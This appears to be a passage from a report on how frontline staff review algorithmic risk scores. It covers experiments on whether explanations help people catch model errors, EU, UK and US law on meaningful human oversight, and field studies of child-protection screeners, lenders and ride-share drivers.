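People may understand a model better and still be worse at recognising its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Only some participants could see how the model calculated its estimates. They were better than the others at predicting a simple model's output, but worse at noticing when the estimate for an unusual apartment was badly wrong. The extra information seems to have distracted them from the apartment itself.

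A much larger experiment for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the effect of explanations depends on the type of error. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 adults to imagine they had applied for credit and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision. Participants saw five applications, two decided correctly and three with different kinds of error.

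The control group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, with the applicant's figures next to those of the average past applicant. A second group saw only the facts the algorithm used and how important each was. A third saw those facts and the averages, and a fourth also saw the exact rule behind the decision. The table shows how often the control group judged each decision correctly and how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups scored.

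| Decision | All available data | Facts used | Facts used and averages | Facts, averages and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejection based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Rejection based too heavily on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Rejection that ignored a relevant fact | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

More detail about the algorithm helped slightly with the one mistake that people could check directly, where the explanation said the applicant had a debt collection account but the profile said they did not. The extra detail made people worse at challenging the other two mistakes, where the algorithm had correctly followed a bad rule. In one of these, the algorithm rejected an applicant with an income of £180,000 because of debt collection accounts. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the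 rule may have checked whether the algorithm had followed it instead of asking whether the rule made sense.

The control group accepted correct decisions about as often as the others, so it wasn't simply more suspicious. A likelier reason for its success is that its list included facts the algorithm had ignored. An applicant's income of £280,000 would stand out next to a much lower average, but the other explanations left income out if the algorithm hadn't used it. If that is the reason, people needed information about what the model had missed, rather than less information, to spot the mistake.

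The fuller explanations also made people more confident about challenging a wrong decision. In the control group, 72% felt confident, and the other groups were 4 to 6 points higher, although those groups judged the decisions less accurately overall. The experiment can't show whether an explanation is better than none, because every participant got one. The participants were also consumers, whereas credit staff might have known from experience that the rule was unreasonable.

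### What the combined evidence shows about teams

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They usually did better than people working alone, so the AI helped them, but not enough for them to match the AI when it was the stronger of the two.

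Results did not differ significantly between studies that explained the AI's advice and studies that didn't. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the studies also differed in their tasks and participants, but it agrees with most of the experiments that tested explanations directly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) cites two more experiments. In one, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's advice but no more accurate. In the other, explanations sometimes made joint decisions less accurate.

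Vaccaro and colleagues included experiments published up to 2023. Later research has been more specific. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority ran an experiment on which mistakes people notice, and Daish and colleagues tested whether an explanation of bias makes decisions fairer. Language models can now write reasons that are much more fluent than a list of six facts, but none of the experiments above tested them, so they don't show whether such reasons would work better.

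### Making it cheaper to check

The best case for explanations is based on the effort it takes to check an AI's answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh that effort against the likely benefit. In their five experiments, 731 participants had to find the correct exit from a maze with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong.

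When people solved mazes with an AI's help, explanations made them less likely to accept its wrong answers on hard mazes but made no difference on easy ones, where people could find the exit themselves. An explanation could show the AI's route, and checking whether a route crosses a wall takes much less work than solving a hard maze. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow or a correct answer paid more.

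The same reasoning applies to staff with a queue of cases. Checking a score is worthwhile if

q × B > c

where q is the chance that the score is wrong, B is the benefit of catching a mistake, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose 10% of scores are seriously wrong and catching one is worth 20 minutes of a worker's time. A check is then worth up to two minutes. If the worker would have to read the whole file for 15 minutes, accepting the score is a sensible response to the workload. If an explanation points to one doubtful record that takes a minute to open, checking becomes worthwhile.

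Fok and Weld go further in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify that the AI's answer is correct. Understanding how the AI reached the answer isn't enough, they say, and for most decisions no explanation makes verification easy. This would account for the difference between the maze and the fraud queue. A person can verify a maze solution by checking that the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a mismatch between two addresses is only evidence of fraud.

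Risk scores are especially hard to verify because they concern the future. A judge can't tell from a list of reasons whether a defendant will miss court next month. A worker can still check some of the facts behind the prediction, as consumers did when they spotted the debt collection account that did not exist. But a score can be wrong even if every fact is right, and that kind of mistake is much harder to find.

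One objection to Fok and Weld is that an explanation can expose a bad reason even when nobody can verify the answer. If a model predicts pneumonia because a patient is over 80, a doctor can ignore the prediction without knowing the true diagnosis. This should work in principle, but Jabbour and colleagues found little benefit when they gave doctors the chance to do it. The explanation probably has to name the bad reason, such as "aged over 80", because a coloured patch on an X-ray leaves the doctor to guess it.

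### Can an explanation make decisions fairer?

Daish and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, which warned people about bias in the AI. They asked 48 American volunteers to grant or deny parole to candidates based on real criminal records. The volunteers decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with the recommendation and a chart showing how much the AI favoured one ethnic group. The researchers balanced the cases so that race and sex had no connection with reoffending.

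Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. The AI could hardly have improved the volunteers' accuracy, because the researchers had arranged for its recommendations to be right only half the time. But the volunteers' decisions did appear fairer. The average gap between a volunteer's accuracy for Black and white candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points when volunteers worked alone to 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the charts. The gap between men and women fell by a similar amount, even though the charts didn't mention sex.

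The number of decisions, rather than the charts, may account for the whole improvement. Each volunteer made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts, and gaps that arise by chance tend to shrink as the number of decisions grows. With 8 decisions there were only four candidates from each racial group, so someone who treats both groups identically can easily get three right in one group and two in the other, which counts as a 25-point gap.

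Suppose every volunteer had a 60% chance of judging any candidate correctly, whatever the candidate's race. The average gap that would arise by chance is close to what the researchers observed:

| Condition | Candidates per racial group | Average gap expected by chance | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 27 points | 26.6 points |
| With the AI | 8 | 19 points | 16.7 points |
| With the AI and chart | 16 | 14 points | 11.1 points |

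Daish and colleagues say they simulated this problem beforehand and found it made no significant difference. The calculation above suggests otherwise, at least for the gap in accuracy. They could settle this by comparing the first eight decisions in each condition or by repeating the experiment with equal numbers.

The other main finding has a similar problem. The share of parole denials that were correct, averaged across volunteers, rose from 45% when they decided alone to 63% with the charts. But half of the candidates had reoffended, so volunteers who judged 60% of cases correctly overall must have been right in more than half of their combined denials. The 45% average is therefore probably due to volunteers who denied parole to very few people, which is more likely with only eight cases.

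The charts were also generated at random and did not describe a real model. Volunteers correctly identified the amount of bias shown in 65% of cases and its direction in 60%, so many misread the charts, and they found this display the hardest to use. Warning staff about a known bias may still be a good idea. If a tool did overestimate the risk for one group, the warning would give staff information they couldn't get from the case file, unlike the SHAP bars shown to the fraud analysts.

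### When is an explanation likely to help?

An explanation improves decisions only if it helps people tell right scores from wrong ones. If it makes them more sceptical of every score, they will catch more mistakes but also reject more correct scores. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. If an explanation leads staff to correct 4 more of the 20 wrong scores but also to reject 5 more of the 80 right ones, they make one more wrong decision overall.

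More generally, let a be the share of scores that are right. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, an explanation improves decisions only if

(1 − a) × (increase in the share of wrong scores corrected) > a × (increase in the share of right scores rejected)

If a model is right 80% of the time, an explanation improves overall accuracy only if it increases how often people reject wrong predictions by more than four times as much as it increases how often they reject correct ones. The required ratio rises as models improve, reaching 19 for a model that is right 95% of the time. This may be why varied counterfactuals helped Ibrahim and colleagues' participants when the model was wrong but did not make them more accurate overall.

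A worker can meet that standard more easily with information the model lacks, such as the caller's account in child protection. The explanations shown to the fraud analysts mostly pointed to payment details the analysts could already see. The analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they wanted reasons they could easily check against other data, along with a record of how accurate earlier explanations had been.

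## What does the law expect the human reviewer to understand?

The fraud analysts wanted reasons they could check against other data. In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) required something similar for agents who review alerts about air passengers. Its judgment in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case brought by a Belgian human rights group, is unusually specific about what a reviewer must be able to do.

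### Alerts about air passengers

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send each country's Passenger Information Unit their passengers' booking details, such as itineraries, payments and baggage. The unit's software compares these details with databases of wanted people and with criteria that officials have set in advance, to find anyone who might be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An agent has to review any match by non-automated means before the unit can pass it to the police or another authority.

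The CJEU cited European Commission figures showing that, in 2018 and 2019, reviewers rejected at least five out of every six people the software had identified. The positive predictive value was therefore at most 17%, close to the 15% fraud rate in the merchant's queue. The share of flagged passengers who were really involved in serious crime could be even lower, because this calculation assumes that every match the reviewers upheld was correct.

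The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". In paragraph 194, the court concluded that this rules out machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. In paragraph 195, it added that if nobody can work out why a program produced a match, the agent's review may become pointless and the passenger may be unable to challenge the result in court.

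Paragraphs 194 and 195 cover slightly different systems. A random forest that developers trained once and then froze does not change its own weights, so a literal reading of paragraph 194 would permit it. But an agent could not follow why it had flagged a particular passenger, which is the problem in paragraph 195. A scorecard that the agent can add up would avoid both objections. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, calls the scope of the ban debatable.

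### What the agents have to check

Under paragraphs 202 to 213, a unit may forward a match only if the review leaves grounds for a reasonable suspicion and the agents have no reason to believe that the processing led to discriminatory results. The unit must therefore give its agents "objective review criteria" for checking whether the match concerns someone who may really be involved in serious crime and whether the automated processing was free of discrimination.

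An agent with a single file can do the first check much more easily than the second. Suppose a criterion flags people who pay cash for one-way tickets, and most of the people it flags belong to one ethnic group. The agent couldn't see this from an individual booking and would need figures on many matches, which someone else in the unit would have to compile.

The judgment also requires consistency within each national unit. According to paragraph 205, countries need clear and precise rules that support the agents' analysis and "guarantee a uniform administrative practice within the PIU" (Passenger Information Unit). This does not require Belgian and Spanish agents to decide alike. The court also linked uniformity to non-discrimination, so agents who all made the same biased decisions would not comply.

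The court did not say how to measure uniformity or how much disagreement is acceptable. A unit could have two agents review the same matches separately and calculate kappa, but the judgment does not require this. The Council of the EU (2022) observed in a working paper that the judgment sets clear requirements but does not specify how countries should meet them. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) criticises the court for giving no guidance on uniform implementation and for overlooking automation bias. In Verfassungsblog's *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions* (2023), Evelien Brouwer adds that countries keep wide discretion over what counts as an objective criterion, and that officers' experience can bring their personal biases into the review.

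The EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, found "a substantial lack of implementation efforts" almost three years after the judgment (*Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive*, 2025).

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, extends some of these ideas to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists most of the relevant uses, including police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, so VioGén would probably qualify if its weighted checklist counts as AI under the Act. The annex also lists credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so the rules below would probably not help fraud analysts like the merchant's.

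The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the European Commission's online text of the Act, *Article 13* requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the circumstances that could affect it. They need to describe the system's capacity to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider could comply without offering SHAP bars or any other explanation of individual scores.

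Article 13 does not mention base rates either, although a different base rate is arguably one of the circumstances that affect accuracy. The deployer therefore has to use its own cases to work out the share of alerts that are correct, which is the most useful number for reviewers.

*Article 14* covers the people who oversee the system. The provider must supply it in such a way that they are able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

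- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

This list covers what the provider makes possible, and a reviewer could still do none of it. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak requirement, since a person can know about the bias and still accept a wrong score. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. But if lawmakers consider this disproportionate, national or EU law can waive it for police and border agencies, whose mistakes can lead to an arrest like Angela Lipps's.

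*Article 26* requires the deployer to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It sets no minimum amount of training and no test. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. It must tell people if it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them, although separate rules apply to the police.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 13, 14 and 26. These articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to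 AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system's output affects them significantly and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Omnibus left the Act's general starting date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates, which suggests that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the EU has postponed the rules that define "high-risk", which are in a different chapter. A deployer could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027, and a court may have to settle the point.

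### Three duties that people often merge

People who call for "explainable" scores may want the reviewer to understand the score, the affected person to receive an explanation, or the auditor to have documentation. These three make different decisions, so they need different information.

| | Reviewer | Affected person | Auditor or supervisory authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has to decide | Whether this alert justifies action | Whether to challenge the decision | Whether the system and its use are lawful |
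| Needs the information | Before the decision takes effect | Soon after the decision | During an inspection or complaint |
| Passenger-data judgment | Objective review criteria, and a match whose reasons the agent can find out | How the matching and review criteria work, but not necessarily the criteria themselves | The criteria, the databases and records of the processing, including each review |
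| AI Act | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Technical documentation and automatic logs |

An organisation can meet one duty and fail the others. A passenger could receive an accurate letter about a match that the agent never understood. An auditor could use a complete log to discover that an agent approved 200 matches in ten minutes, but the log would not have helped the 200 passengers. A careful agent might also reject a match for good reasons and never write them down.

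The CJEU required units to document the human review as well as the automated processing. The AI Act's logging requirement is weaker, because the system generates the logs automatically and they need not contain the reviewer's reasons. That could make Article 86 hard to comply with. A deployer can't explain what role a score played without knowing how the reviewer weighed it, and the log may show only the score and the final decision.

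Secrecy also affects the three groups differently. A passenger deciding whether to sue may learn only how the criteria work in general. Brouwer asks how someone refused a flight could judge their chances in court from that. If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake.

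### When a human decision counts as automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people by automated processing alone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. A 2023 judgment made it much riskier for organisations to try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign off each score.

The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had given a lender unfavourable information about a woman. The lender refused her a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described the method in general terms, withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The EU court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always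 refused a loan when the score was too low.

The judges wanted to avoid a gap in which neither company would explain the score. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. This reasoning is less clearly relevant to an organisation that both produces a score and acts on it, since that organisation has the information to explain both. It still has to show that its reviewers' involvement is real. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice*, a legal commentary, concludes that this involvement must rest on actual reflection. Guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 says that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

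There is no set acceptance rate above which decisions count as drawing strongly on a score. A very high rate would be a warning sign but, as with VioGén, would not prove that staff defer to the score. An employer or agency would have better evidence if its staff recorded what they looked at besides the score.

In 2025 the same court considered what a person can learn about such a score. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated credit assessment, had judged her insufficiently creditworthy. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). If the company claims that the information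 is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

A rejected customer may be entitled to know more about a score than the employee who acted on it, because these GDPR rights belong to the person whose data the organisation uses, not to the employee. Unlike the GDPR's ban, Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human was genuinely involved, although AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects it to remain secondary to the GDPR's right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that Article 86 explanations must allow people to challenge a decision effectively. A reply such as "we considered your score and your application" would be unlikely to do that.

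### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of UK data protection law that covers law enforcement, now contains the same definition. According to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, the changes took effect on 5 February 2026.

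The Act does not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, employers are expected to have a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. By that standard, an officer who can raise a risk level but not lower it has a meaningful say only when the level is too low.

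The legal consequences for a British organisation are now smaller if its reviewers fall short. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO as saying that the law has moved from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. Except where stricter rules for sensitive data apply, an organisation may automate a significant decision if it informs the person, lets them comment, and gives them a way to contest the decision and have a human intervene. That could be better than a token review of every case, because a reviewer who hears from the person may learn something that was missing from the model's data, but it protects only people who complain. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

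### American lenders have to give reasons

American credit law, by contrast, requires reasons for the applicant but does not require a human reviewer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored or considered, but the lender need not explain how or why each one counted against the applicant.

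The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a scorecard. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people whose total was at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. These invented figures show how much the choice can matter:

| Factor | This applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
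|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 18 | 16 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 20 | 22 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is the 8 points for credit history when measured against people who narrowly passed, and the 15 points for income when measured against all applicants. Both reasons are accurate and lawful, but they would give the applicant different ideas about what went wrong. The biggest shortfall depends on the baseline, just as the baseline made three past referrals lower a child's SHAP score.

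The American rule is easier to enforce than "meaningful involvement" because a regulator can compare the stated reasons with the scorecard. It is also narrower, because the reasons describe the lender's calculation but not whether it suits an unusual applicant. A loan officer would have to find that out some other way.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

All the European rules assume that a suitable person with suitable information can catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green challenges this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that they rely on abilities people have not shown. In the research he cites, people accept bad advice and override good advice, and explanations do not reliably help them tell the two apart.

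Green thinks that policies requiring human oversight can be worse than useless. A government may adopt an algorithm that it would otherwise have considered too risky, because a human will check its output. If the check fails, the blame falls on the frontline worker instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that built it. He proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan.

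Reviewers do sometimes catch mistakes. Allegheny's screeners coped well with wrong scores, although they had plenty of independent information. Under Green's proposal, this result would count as evidence for oversight in that county, but other agencies would still need to test their own staff. The evidence from the passenger units is less persuasive. Agents there rejected five out of six matches, so they were hardly deferring blindly, but the figures do not show that they rejected the right people.

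*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that people are in these systems for several reasons besides correcting errors, such as giving someone a hearing or taking responsibility for the outcome. A family facing an investigation could reasonably want a person to consider its case even if software were slightly more accurate. But these reasons support human review only if the law states clearly what the reviewer is there to do. They cannot justify using an inaccurate tool on the grounds that a reviewer will correct it, and it is unfair to hold someone responsible for errors they had no realistic way to detect.

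Defenders of the AI Act can also argue that oversight is only one layer of protection. Under Article 14, oversight is particularly important where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. The CJEU went further by restricting the kind of software that passenger units may use, partly so that review would remain possible. Green's criticism is much weaker against a rule that fits the system to the reviewer than against one that accepts the system as it is and calls for more training.

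His proposal should also account for the mistakes staff make without a tool, since they may end up deciding without one if their agency can't show that they oversee it well. An agency could reasonably adopt a tool with imperfect oversight if staff using it do better than under existing practice, but it would have to measure both.

The AI Act does not clearly require anyone to measure whether human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the choice between checklists, which are simple but may not show whether oversight works, and experiments with real reviewers, which take far more effort. A deployer could complete a checklist covering training, authority and an override button without ever testing whether its staff notice wrong scores.

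## How much does a frontline worker need to be told?

How much a frontline worker needs to be told depends on what they have to do with the score. Staff who only have to make a phone call when an alert arrives need an instruction. Staff who weigh the score against other evidence need to know what it means and how far to rely on it. Staff who must defend a decision to the person affected may need to see everything the decision was based on.

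### A score with a fixed response

An organisation can argue that it should tell staff almost nothing about the model. It knows its own base rates and costs, so it can work out the action threshold once, and probably better than hundreds of busy people could. If staff aren't shown a percentage, they can't misread it. Two workers told to phone the cardholder within an hour will do the same thing, and if the threshold is wrong, whoever set it is to blame. Fixed responses also change what staff do, as Kentucky's bail recommendations and Allegheny's high-risk default did.

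Giving frontline workers a rule without explaining the software works well when the response is routine and its first step takes little effort and is easy to undo. The principal at Kenwood High School could have followed the rule "do nothing unless central security calls you" without knowing how the software finds guns.

A fixed response to the score works badly when the worker knows something that matters. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing 13 call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County. In one referral, the score seemed to be high mainly because the data included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller made worrying allegations about a relative who was visiting the child and wasn't in the model's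 data. Staff went against the score both times, whereas a fixed response would have sent an investigator to the first family and nobody to the second.

### A score with its meaning, reliability and reasons

Workers who use discretion add information that the model lacks, but they can't combine it properly with the score unless they know what the score already includes. Suppose a family's score is a 20% risk, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the caller reports a parent's drug use. If that fact doubles the odds and the score didn't include it, the odds become 1 to 2 and the risk rises to 33%. If the score already included it, the risk is still 20%. With an action threshold of 25%, a screener who assumes the drug use was left out would investigate, and one who assumes it was included would not.

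Allegheny's screeners could easily make this mistake. In 2018, at the request of staff, the county's model began to include the broad type of allegation, such as "Caregiver Substance Abuse". The model still leaves out the details of the call, so a screener has to know that it has counted the category but not, for example, that the parent was driving the child at the time.

### Full access to inputs and workings

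The person affected by a decision can ask about any part of it, and a summary prepared for the worker may leave out the fact in dispute. A worker who can see all the inputs can check them and answer.

Withholding details about the model doesn't stop staff from forming theories about it. Kawakami and colleagues found that Allegheny told its staff little because the tool's designers and administrators feared that staff would manipulate the data to get the score they wanted. Screeners still bet informally on what a score would be, often guessing accurately, and talked with colleagues about the scores that surprised them.

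The county's fear is reasonable, because caseworkers elsewhere have adjusted the inputs to a different tool. But Allegheny's model uses saved records, so a screener can't change its inputs much without making those records less complete or accurate, which a supervisor could notice.

It is easier to justify showing workers the inputs to a score than showing them how the model calculates it. Few workers ask to see the rule behind a score, and in the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, seeing the rule made people worse at spotting a bad one. A worker who has to justify a decision should be able to open every record behind the score and know whom to ask about the model.

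| Task | What the worker needs to see | What can stay elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Routine response | The action, the deadline, and whether anyone has cancelled the alert | The score and the reasons for it |
| Discretionary judgement | What the score means, how reliable it is, what it leaves out, and reasons linked to records | The model's weights |
| Decision that the worker must justify to the person affected | All of that, plus every input for this case and a record of how the worker used the score | The full workings, held by a specialist who can answer questions |

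### Drivers who made up the reasons

Workers who don't know why a system made a decision may still have to explain it. Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Frontstage Mediation Work*, interviewed 16 drivers for Shucle, a South Korean service that puts several passengers in one vehicle. Software chooses the route and the order of stops, which the drivers follow. Passengers still asked the drivers about detours, though they had little training in how the software decides and no access to its reasoning.

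When a new pickup changed the route, the drivers improvised explanations. One told passengers that somebody else had joined, another that routes change because the service is shared, and a third that this was the most efficient route overall. All three could be true of the same detour, but passengers would learn what had happened only from the first. The third explanation was a claim about the software that the driver couldn't check. Some drivers also apologised for delays they hadn't caused, and one admitted speeding to make up the time.

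Sohn and colleagues warn that such explanations can differ from the system's actual logic and make the service less consistent and accountable. They relied on interviews, so they can't say how often the drivers' explanations were wrong. A late passenger loses far less than a family under investigation. But a caseworker who has only a number would be under the same pressure to give a plausible answer, and the family would have more reason to rely on the answer.

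One accurate sentence explaining each route change would probably have been enough for the drivers. They didn't need to know how the routing algorithm worked, and they had no use for an error rate because they couldn't change its decisions.

### Lenders and their unusual cases

In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied the people who review automated decisions on consumer loans. They used desk research, round tables and expert interviews to map each person and system that contributes to a decision. They argue that a lender should make reviewers liable for an outcome only if it also gives them the means to influence that outcome.

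Crootof, Kaminski and Price listed nine roles for a human in the loop, and Züger and colleagues add a tenth, handling special cases. A reviewer needs information specific to that role. If a lender's software decides ordinary applications and passes on unusual ones, the reviewer mostly sees applicants unlike those the model was trained on. The model's average accuracy would then be misleading, and the reviewer might benefit most from knowing why the software passed the case on.

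They also point out that front-desk staff rarely set the lender's goals. They say a good lending decision must at least be profitable, unlikely to end in default, and legal. An adviser who knows the applicant's risk of default but not how much risk the lender will accept still can't decide. Interviews and process maps can identify such gaps in what staff know, but they can't show how much filling them would improve reviewers' decisions.

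### What the Colorado screeners wanted

Zytek and colleagues worked with 19 child protection staff in Colorado over about a year to design and test Sibyl, which displays the reasons for a risk score. Before designing it, they watched three teams decide seven to nine past cases each, with a score from 1 to 20 but no reasons for it. One team said it didn't know "enough of what the score means to know how to accurately use it". Teams tended to ignore scores that didn't match their own view, although one team looked again at a family's history because the score was surprisingly high.

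Thirteen staff then used Sibyl to review cases that combined invented data with real, anonymised descriptions of allegations. They completed 73 reviews and marked which displays had helped.

| Display | Share of reviews in which staff found it helpful |
|---|---|
| List of facts that raised or lowered this score | 91.8% |
| Past cases with the same score, and how many ended in removal | 20.5% |
| What-if tool for changing facts | 16.4% |
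| Overall importance of each fact to the model | 0% |

Staff wanted to know about the case and showed almost no interest in the model. They thought general information about the model might be better suited to training.

The explanations often failed because the facts in them were confusing. The first version listed more than 400 facts. Age and age band were separate entries, so the band could appear to matter a lot while the age did not. Staff also had to work out what "child has siblings: false" meant. The designers cut the default list to ten facts, combined the age entries, and changed the siblings entry to "child does not have siblings".

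The underlying model was a regression, one of the simplest kinds. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, conclude that a model is only as interpretable as the facts that go into it. An office that buys a scorecard because it is easy to read should therefore check that the entries are clear before looking at the arithmetic. They draw on experience with several projects and don't test whether clearer facts lead to better decisions.

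The Sibyl study didn't measure decisions either. The most common reason staff gave for trusting the model was that its score agreed with their own view, which suggests that some liked the list because it confirmed what they already thought. Zytek and colleagues also saw no sign that staff used the explanations to correct the model's mistakes.

Less experienced users may react differently. Twelve data and social scientists with no background in child protection tried the same displays, and more explanation didn't make up for their unfamiliarity with the work. They said they had relied heavily on the model in 46.4% of reviews, compared with 15.6% for the staff. One had "no idea what is going on" in a case and deferred to the model completely.

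### What the Allegheny screeners wanted

In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) showed 12 of Allegheny's screeners and supervisors ideas for a better display, though not everyone saw every idea.

| Idea | Response |
|---|---|
| Choose which facts or relatives the score includes | All 8 thought it would help |
| Facts the model used, beside facts it could not use | 6 of 8 thought it would help |
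| Facts the worker may have missed | 6 of 7 thought it would help at least somewhat |
| Outcomes of similar past cases | 6 of 9 thought it would help at least somewhat |
| Feedback on the worker's own past decisions | 4 of 6 thought it would help at least somewhat |

The most popular idea would give staff more control as well as more information. Staff wanted to remove details from the calculation, such as dead relatives or a father's jail term from ten years ago. Some worried that this could introduce bias and suggested safeguards, such as showing supervisors both the original and the adjusted score with a written reason for the change. But a model's accuracy figures apply to the data its developers tested it on. If one screener removes the jail term and another leaves it in, the same family gets two scores, and possibly neither is still calibrated. Staff could get much of the benefit by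 leaving the score alone and recording why they gave it less weight.

They also wanted detail behind each reason. One screener who was shown "mother's fourth referral" asked what the reports had said, because feuding parents or neighbours sometimes report one another repeatedly. The phrase is clear, but a screener can't tell from it whether the child is in danger, and a link to the four reports might make that possible.

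These reactions came from a dozen people in one office who were shown sketches and made no real decisions with them. They also had years of experience with the tool. Their requests are good evidence of what confused them, but weaker evidence of what would improve their decisions.

### What could appear beside a score?

The example below is for a child with a score of 15 in Colorado, where that score meant a 14% chance of removal. The other details are invented.

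| Item | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome and period | "14% chance of removal from home within two years" | Staff were confused about the outcome, but its effect on decisions is untested |
| Comparison group | "Average for referred children: 5%" | The group changes the figure, but people can misread a comparison |
| Error rate at this score | "Of 100 past children with this score, 86 were not removed" | Little sign that people use reliability figures well |
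| Facts the model did not see | "Not included: what today's caller said" | Good but indirect |
| Reasons in the worker's own terms | "Two past referrals, fewer than the average of five" | Staff like them, but most experiments found no better decisions |
| Permitted actions | "Close, assess or investigate" | Recommendations change decisions, not necessarily for the better |
| Route for escalation | "If unsure, call the duty supervisor" | Individual cases only |

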